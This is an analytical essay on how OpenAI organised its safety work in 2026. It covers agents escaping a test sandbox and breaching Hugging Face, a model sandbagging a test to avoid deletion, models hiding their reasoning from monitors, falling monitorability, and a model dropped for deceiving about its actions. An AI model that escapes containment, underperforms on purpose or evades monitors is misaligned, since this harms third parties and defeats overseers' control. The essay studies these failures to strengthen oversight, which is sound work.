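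The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI then moved its seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. That is fairly different from testing models, so disbanding the team probably changed safety work less than the other reorganisations did, although The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor.

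Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company in July 2026. OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

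In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this but agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of separate risks such as biology and hacking. OpenAI told The Next Web that these research leaders all report to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

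The Next Web objected that no single team now has a complete view. Jain could still form one if everyone reports to her, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on self-improving AI systems.

The August change may also have been smaller than it appeared in headlines. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. This is one person's recollection, but it closely resembles Feigenbaum's warning about a job that belongs to everybody.

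### The arguments for and against integration

The best argument for integration is that a safety team at the end of the process arrives too late, after months of training have formed the model's behaviour and the company has spent the money. A safety researcher who works with the training team can object to a reward before it shapes the model, which might have prevented the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A check before release also cannot prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it.

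The best argument against this arrangement is that Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If a test suggests delaying a model her researchers have built, the people who must press the objection work for her. Even if she suppresses nothing, staff who expect an unwelcome reception may treat a borderline result as a pass.

The first argument supports moving technique and duty into training, while the second supports leaving authority and judgement elsewhere. A company could do both by seating its safety researchers beside the training team and sending their test results straight to somebody outside the research division. At OpenAI that could be the Safety Advisory Group, but the company's top leaders had the power to reject the group's recommendations long before July 2026. The reorganisation changed who prepares the evidence more than who holds the veto.

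### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual refusals reduced. Agents running on the models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and about a week later OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

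OpenAI's response came in stages:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, kept its largest run on hold and began rewriting the Preparedness Framework |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models after an agent slipped through a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot |
| 28 September | Proposed safety documentation as a condition for continuing frontier training; the press reported the same day that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
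| 23 October | Described stronger isolation for training and its plans for resuming |
| 18 November | Described the safety reviews between stages |

OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down: the breach, and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

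By October OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models tried to escape from virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), find new routes to the internet, and send messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

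### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI applies the idea to training and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.

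Such a case might claim that the agents in a run will not cause serious harm outside it, and support the claim with three lines of argument. The measures below are OpenAI's, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists them, and the last column adds a way in which each might fail:

| Argument | Evidence OpenAI suggests | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward bad behaviour | People and AI agents check the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests | The model finds a cheat that the graders don't recognise |
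| The agents can't get out | Models from the same run repeatedly attack the barriers | The model becomes more capable after the last attack |
| Somebody would notice and stop them | Live monitoring alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically, and nobody can alter the records | The model stops writing its plans down |

The automatic pause resembles Toyota's andon cord. A false alarm wastes some computing time, and the run stops without anyone having to argue for it. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders never be given a model's written reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors.

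The combined strength of the three arguments depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose agents escape in one run in 100 and monitors miss one misbehaving agent in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 1,000. But an agent skilled enough to escape is probably also better than average at avoiding monitors. If monitors miss half of such agents, the figure is one run in 200, five times as high. Multiplying the average failure rates together ignores this link, so reviewers of a safety case need to ask about it.

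OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model. If the training team writes the safety case and its own managers approve it, nobody independent checks the work, which was also the flaw in Boeing's plan to let mechanics verify their own work.

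### Embedded evaluators and state law

Outside evaluation lets people with no stake in a launch judge the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes *embedded evaluators* as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model's development, question staff and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so these evaluators have no veto.

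METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried the arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The two researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The public received a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators could not independently reveal any removals.

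METR got better terms at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could disclose this and identify which conclusions depended on that evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

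In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) set out the terms:

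| Assessor | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
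| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms include a useful protection, which lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

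Time is another limit. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, complained that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR over the breach, and he wrote that the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that all three had broken clear policies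 on sensitive information and that it had not punished anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI gave no details, so an outsider can't tell who is right. Either way, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

State law adds duties that a company can't drop by rewriting its own policy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the act, says only that the company "may" seek independent evaluations. Enforcement tends to come after the harm. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.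 No court has tested that claim yet.

### Four predictions from the precedents

The factory and software cases suggest that commercially useful techniques pass to the line team first. RLHF and monitoring both fit this pattern. OpenAI already ran guardrails on its customer products, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that those guardrails would have flagged the breach as unsafe. But OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Monitoring a training run earns no revenue and needs about 20% more computing. OpenAI required monitoring for its most capable runs only after the breach.

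A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI trusted the sandbox and thought monitoring unnecessary. Amodei also counts Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biology requests among the steps that hurt the company, so developers sometimes adopt safeguards that customers dislike. Two techniques that fit the prediction are weak evidence for it.

Specialists should also keep standards, adversarial testing and incident response. At OpenAI, they have kept standards. The company's governance framework lists who may propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the lawyers and top executives, but no head of a training team. Adversarial testing is moving, but mostly to outside assessors and AI agents rather than to training teams. Incident response fits this pattern less well. OpenAI had a response plan by May 2026, but after the breach it said it was centralising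 the process, which implies that specialists had not fully controlled it before.

Early evidence from OpenAI runs against the expectation that a safety check weakens once it reports to production. In the months after the safety teams moved under Glaese, the company paused training more than once and scrapped a release. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, Jain herself explained that GPT-6.1 Astra was dropped because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

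That was a fairly easy model to stop, though. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them either, and Altman described the decision as normal business. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. A harder test would be whether a company stops a model that customers love but its safety staff distrust, without outside scrutiny.

OpenAI's gate also showed signs of weakness before the move. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description that a spokesperson called unfair. After the breach, two critics told Fortune (2026) that the escaped model already seemed to meet the framework's Critical level, which would have required stronger safeguards during development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. The reorganisation can hardly have caused a lapse that happened in the same month. These cases suggest that a separate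 reporting line is not enough to make a gate strong, but they are little evidence of whether removing that line makes the gate weaker.

The last prediction is that a serious failure brings central authority back, as it did at Microsoft after 2023. OpenAI's mandatory monitoring, central incident response and stage reviews fit this prediction. But in the same weeks the company was spreading its Preparedness work across other teams, so it brought back central rules without a central team. Microsoft's present arrangement, with security deputies in every division and a council above them, looks similar.

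The breach also doesn't fully explain the changes. Astra's hacking ability would have called for stronger safeguards anyway, and the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September committed it to outside assessments. Some of the new authority may end up outside the companies. According to thezvi, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body for frontier AI by early 2027.

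## Where the security and quality precedents fail for alignment work

*Alignment* means that a model does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training. When Microsoft handed security work to its developers, it had several advantages that alignment work has only in part. Outsiders reported many of the mistakes that got through, the software behaved the same whether or not it was being tested, specialists knew how to fix the common bugs, and a patch could repair the product.

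### Faults that may never come to light

Complaints from car owners and reports from outside researchers could show a company that its line team was neglecting its new quality or security duties. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce much less of this evidence, because it would pass its checks and give most users nothing to complain about.

Deming's inspection rule, which compares the defect rate p with the ratio of inspection cost to failure cost (k1/k2), depends on such evidence. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million investigating each new model for hidden faults:

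| Cost if a hidden fault gets out (k2) | The investigation pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1 million |
| No upper limit | Zero |

A factory can estimate p from thousands of parts. An AI developer that has released 20 models and found no hidden fault can conclude only that p is probably below about 14% (the 95% upper limit), assuming it would have noticed a fault. With that record, p could be above or below any of the first three thresholds. In the last row, any chance above zero justifies the $10 million investigation, but it would also justify one costing $10 billion. The developer therefore can't use the rule to decide which checks to run or when it has done enough.

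Deming also assumed that inspection finds the defect. If an investigation finds only a share d of hidden faults, it pays when p × d is above k1/k2. With p at 1% and k2 at $100 billion, the $10 million investigation must find more than 1 in 100 hidden faults to be worth the money. Nobody knows d for faults that a model conceals.

The incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt that AI failures stay hidden for long. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists other incidents. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of another company's test environment and hacked several firms. Developers also catch some failures themselves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let a few staff use a model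 built for long tasks, and they saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access.

Security failures can stay hidden too, as the theft of Microsoft's signing key did until a customer noticed, so the difference is one of degree, though it may be large. The AI incidents that people know about mostly left traces on somebody else's computers. Even so, independent researchers took months to discover that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Software companies also have public lists of known vulnerabilities, whereas *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) reports that NIST found no validated monitoring methods for AI systems in use and no agreed definitions for reporting incidents.

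### A product that reacts to inspection

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes *evaluation awareness* as a model's ability to tell tests from real use and adapt its behaviour accordingly. Apollo and OpenAI studied a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A test that works early in training may therefore be much less informative by the end.

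Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a later OpenAI study of six models. On one test, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. They did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of real programming sessions. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 80% of the time during evaluation and 10% of the time in real use, it will cheat on 2% of tasks during evaluation and 9% in real use.

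The figures don't show that these models behaved better when they were suspicious, and they leave out suspicion that a model did not write down. But models have acted on what they learned about a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing result, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

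Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express. This limit is sensible if the training team responds by making tests more realistic. But a team could also meet it by training the model not to mention its suspicions, in which case the model could still recognise tests and developers would be less able to detect it.

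### Why some detection methods should stay outside training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model used as a monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it read the first model's written reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions and results. The researchers then penalised the first model when the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer wrote down its intention, so the monitor missed it.

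The rewards explain why. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, cheating always gets a pass worth 1 point, and a cheat that the monitor catches earns nothing:

| What the model does | Chance of being caught | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cheats and writes down its plan | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
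| Cheats without writing down its plan | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Training reinforces whatever behavior gets the most reward, which is now cheating that goes undetected. The number of alarms falls, just as it would if the model had become honest.

Training against harmful answers is less risky than training against suspicious reasoning, because the answer is what the developer wants to change. Suspicious reasoning is only evidence of a problem, and training can remove the evidence without removing the problem. The same is probably true of training against tests for sandbagging or tools meant to detect deception in a model's inner workings.

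A developer can still use these methods during training if it treats an alarm as a reason to stop and investigate. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and a monitor catches 90% of them without false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 sound models and 50 faulty ones pass, so about 9% of the models that pass are faulty. The monitor influences only one decision per run, but if it also set rewards, it would influence many thousands of small adjustments, any of which could teach the model to avoid detection. This advantage shrinks if the training team keeps changing its methods until the alarm stops, which is a good reason for someone else to run the monitor.

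Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers' decisions might damage their ability to monitor reasoning. Developers can also expose the reasoning to training by accident. In some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the graders that set rewards could read it, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic made the same mistake. OpenAI's analysis offered evidence that its mistake had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Small amounts of exposure may therefore do little harm, as Baker and colleagues' results also suggest.

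### GPT-6 Astra and the decline of monitoring

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Monitorability*, the degree to which overseers can tell what a model is doing, had therefore decreased. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra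 model*.

OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that reveals less may receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. Other OpenAI alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement may well be real, though its size is harder to judge because Astra is harder to monitor.

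Part of the decline seems to come from ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better text prediction and some changes to a network's design let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

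Competition could speed up the decline. Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, and several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared other companies would take the idea further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In a British test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it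 also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor got worse. One risk is that models from the same family have the same blind spots.

Security specialists have long dealt with opponents who adapt. Virus writers test their programs against antivirus products, and some malicious programs stay harmless when they detect an analyst's test machine. Auditors face people who tidy up before a visit. AI developers could learn from the secret tests, unannounced checks and outside attackers used in this work. But unlike a security team, an AI developer may train the opponent it is trying to catch, since the same training that improves the model can also teach it to avoid the monitor.

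### Which alignment techniques are mature

The SDL spread remedies that specialists already understood, such as safer ways of copying text. Some AI safety work has reached a similar stage, while other parts are still research:

| Method | What it addresses | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting a new model with old *jailbreaks*, prompts that once got round a model's refusals | Attacks that testers have already found | Fairly settled, and similar to retesting software for old bugs |
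| Tests for help with biological weapons or hacking | What people could do with the model | OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) called its tests in these areas mature, but sandbagging could undermine them |
| Monitoring actions and written reasoning | Cheating, escape and sabotage | New, with limits that are "poorly understood", according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) |
| Tests for sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Abilities or intentions that a model conceals | Still a research category in OpenAI's 2025 framework |
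| Showing that a model will behave well when nobody checks | Alignment itself | No accepted method |

Training teams can take over the first method now. If they were made responsible for the last, they would have no technique for it and would probably use whatever test was available.

Microsoft's developers, however, started with immature methods that Lipner himself thought awful, and the central team revised the SDL as new classes of attack appeared. Waiting for perfect alignment methods could also leave training teams with no safety duties while they build stronger models.

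The security and quality precedents support starting alignment work early, but in software, old remedies generally kept working after new attacks appeared. Fuzzing, for example, still found buffer overflows after attackers had moved on to other flaws. In alignment, a method that caught faults in one model can work less well on a more capable successor, as Astra's tests suggest. When training teams take over monitoring, specialists therefore need to check regularly that it still works, including on faults it used to catch.

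### Patches and harm that nobody can undo

Developers can withdraw a hosted model faster than Microsoft could repair Windows on customers' computers. OpenAI took about a day to restore the older version of GPT-4o. For research runs, it has since built a system called Control Room that stops output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own control.

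Control Room can't reverse what a model has already done, and someone first has to notice the problem and give the order. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI noticed too late. If a model has given a user working instructions for a weapon, the user still has them after the model is switched off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies either. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses several criteria to decide which risks get priority, and one is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

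Security failures can cause irreversible harm too. Microsoft could replace its stolen key but could not recover the emails the hackers had downloaded. But the institutions that deal with such a theft still exist afterwards and can learn from it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Whether that would happen is uncertain, but fixing faults after release assumes that people will still be able to fix them.

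Companies also had more time to make the earlier transfers. Microsoft made its SDL compulsory two and a half years after the Gates memo. OpenAI published a reassuring paper about written reasoning and, only six months later, reported that Astra was harder to monitor. A method may be less effective on the next model by the time specialists have packaged it for the training team.

Companies can slow down, as Microsoft did in 2002. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, and Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any incident. These pauses are short compared with the time it takes to develop new safety methods. OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other companies had comparable standards.

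Altman and Brockman have proposed common limits on capability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit, and the test at the first limit would focus on monitorability. Development would then wait for the methods to catch up. They suggest setting the limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

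Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### Precedents built on independence

Some industries had already decided that certain judgements should not be left to the people who make the product. Their approach may suit alignment work better than the security and quality precedents do where the evidence is weak and a mistake could be irreversible.

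The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it. According to Warwick, the accident board found that NASA had been putting cost and schedule ahead of safety. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member.

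The board recommended an independent technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters. According to Spaceflight Now, its duties would include setting technical standards, analysing hazards and independently verifying that a shuttle was ready for launch. Only the authority could grant exceptions to the standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power matters most for alignment. If a training team can classify a model's odd behaviour as a harmless glitch, much as the shuttle programme came to accept falling foam, it can keep the problem from everyone else.

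A task group that reviewed NASA's return to flight felt that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to SpaceRef. It is hard to tell from the shuttle's later record whether the change worked. NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights up to Columbia and none in the 22 that followed, but at the old rate there would have been about a 67% chance of no loss in 22 flights. A company that trains a few large models a year would have just as much trouble proving that an independent authority helped.

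Banks use models to predict losses on loans and trades. In 2011 US regulators told banks to subject these models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get the models changed. The reviewers needed competence, influence and the right incentives. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 rules. It still emphasises "effective independent challenge", according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

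Banks have an advantage that AI developers lack, because borrowers eventually repay or default, and reviewers can compare the results with the predictions. Even so, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012 after its reviewers approved a flawed risk model that the trading unit was eager to use. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents from the rule.

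*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) adapts a related system for AI companies. Research and product teams are the first line and manage the risks of their own work. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise and challenge those teams. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues that auditors could find weak practices, give the board a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. Internal auditors could also check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which none of its four outside assessors will do. Schuett warns that an audit function slows work, depends on the auditors' skill and can fall under senior managers' influence.

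| | NASA's technical authority | Banks' effective challenge | Schuett's three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the daily work** | The shuttle programme | Staff who build and use the models | Research and product teams |
| **What independent staff can do** | Refuse exceptions and decide what is an anomaly | Press for changes to a model | Challenge the teams and report failures to the board |
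| **What they need to do it well** | Sound technical standards | Results to compare with predictions | Rules that are worth following |

All three depend on a way to tell good results from bad ones, which alignment work has only in part. Even an independent reviewer may approve the wrong model if they cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that is good at passing tests. Reviewers therefore need better methods and enough access to use them. Apollo argues that testing a model only through its answers is no longer enough to detect deception, and that evaluators need to see more of its workings. In the British test, OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process Astra's full reasoning. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.
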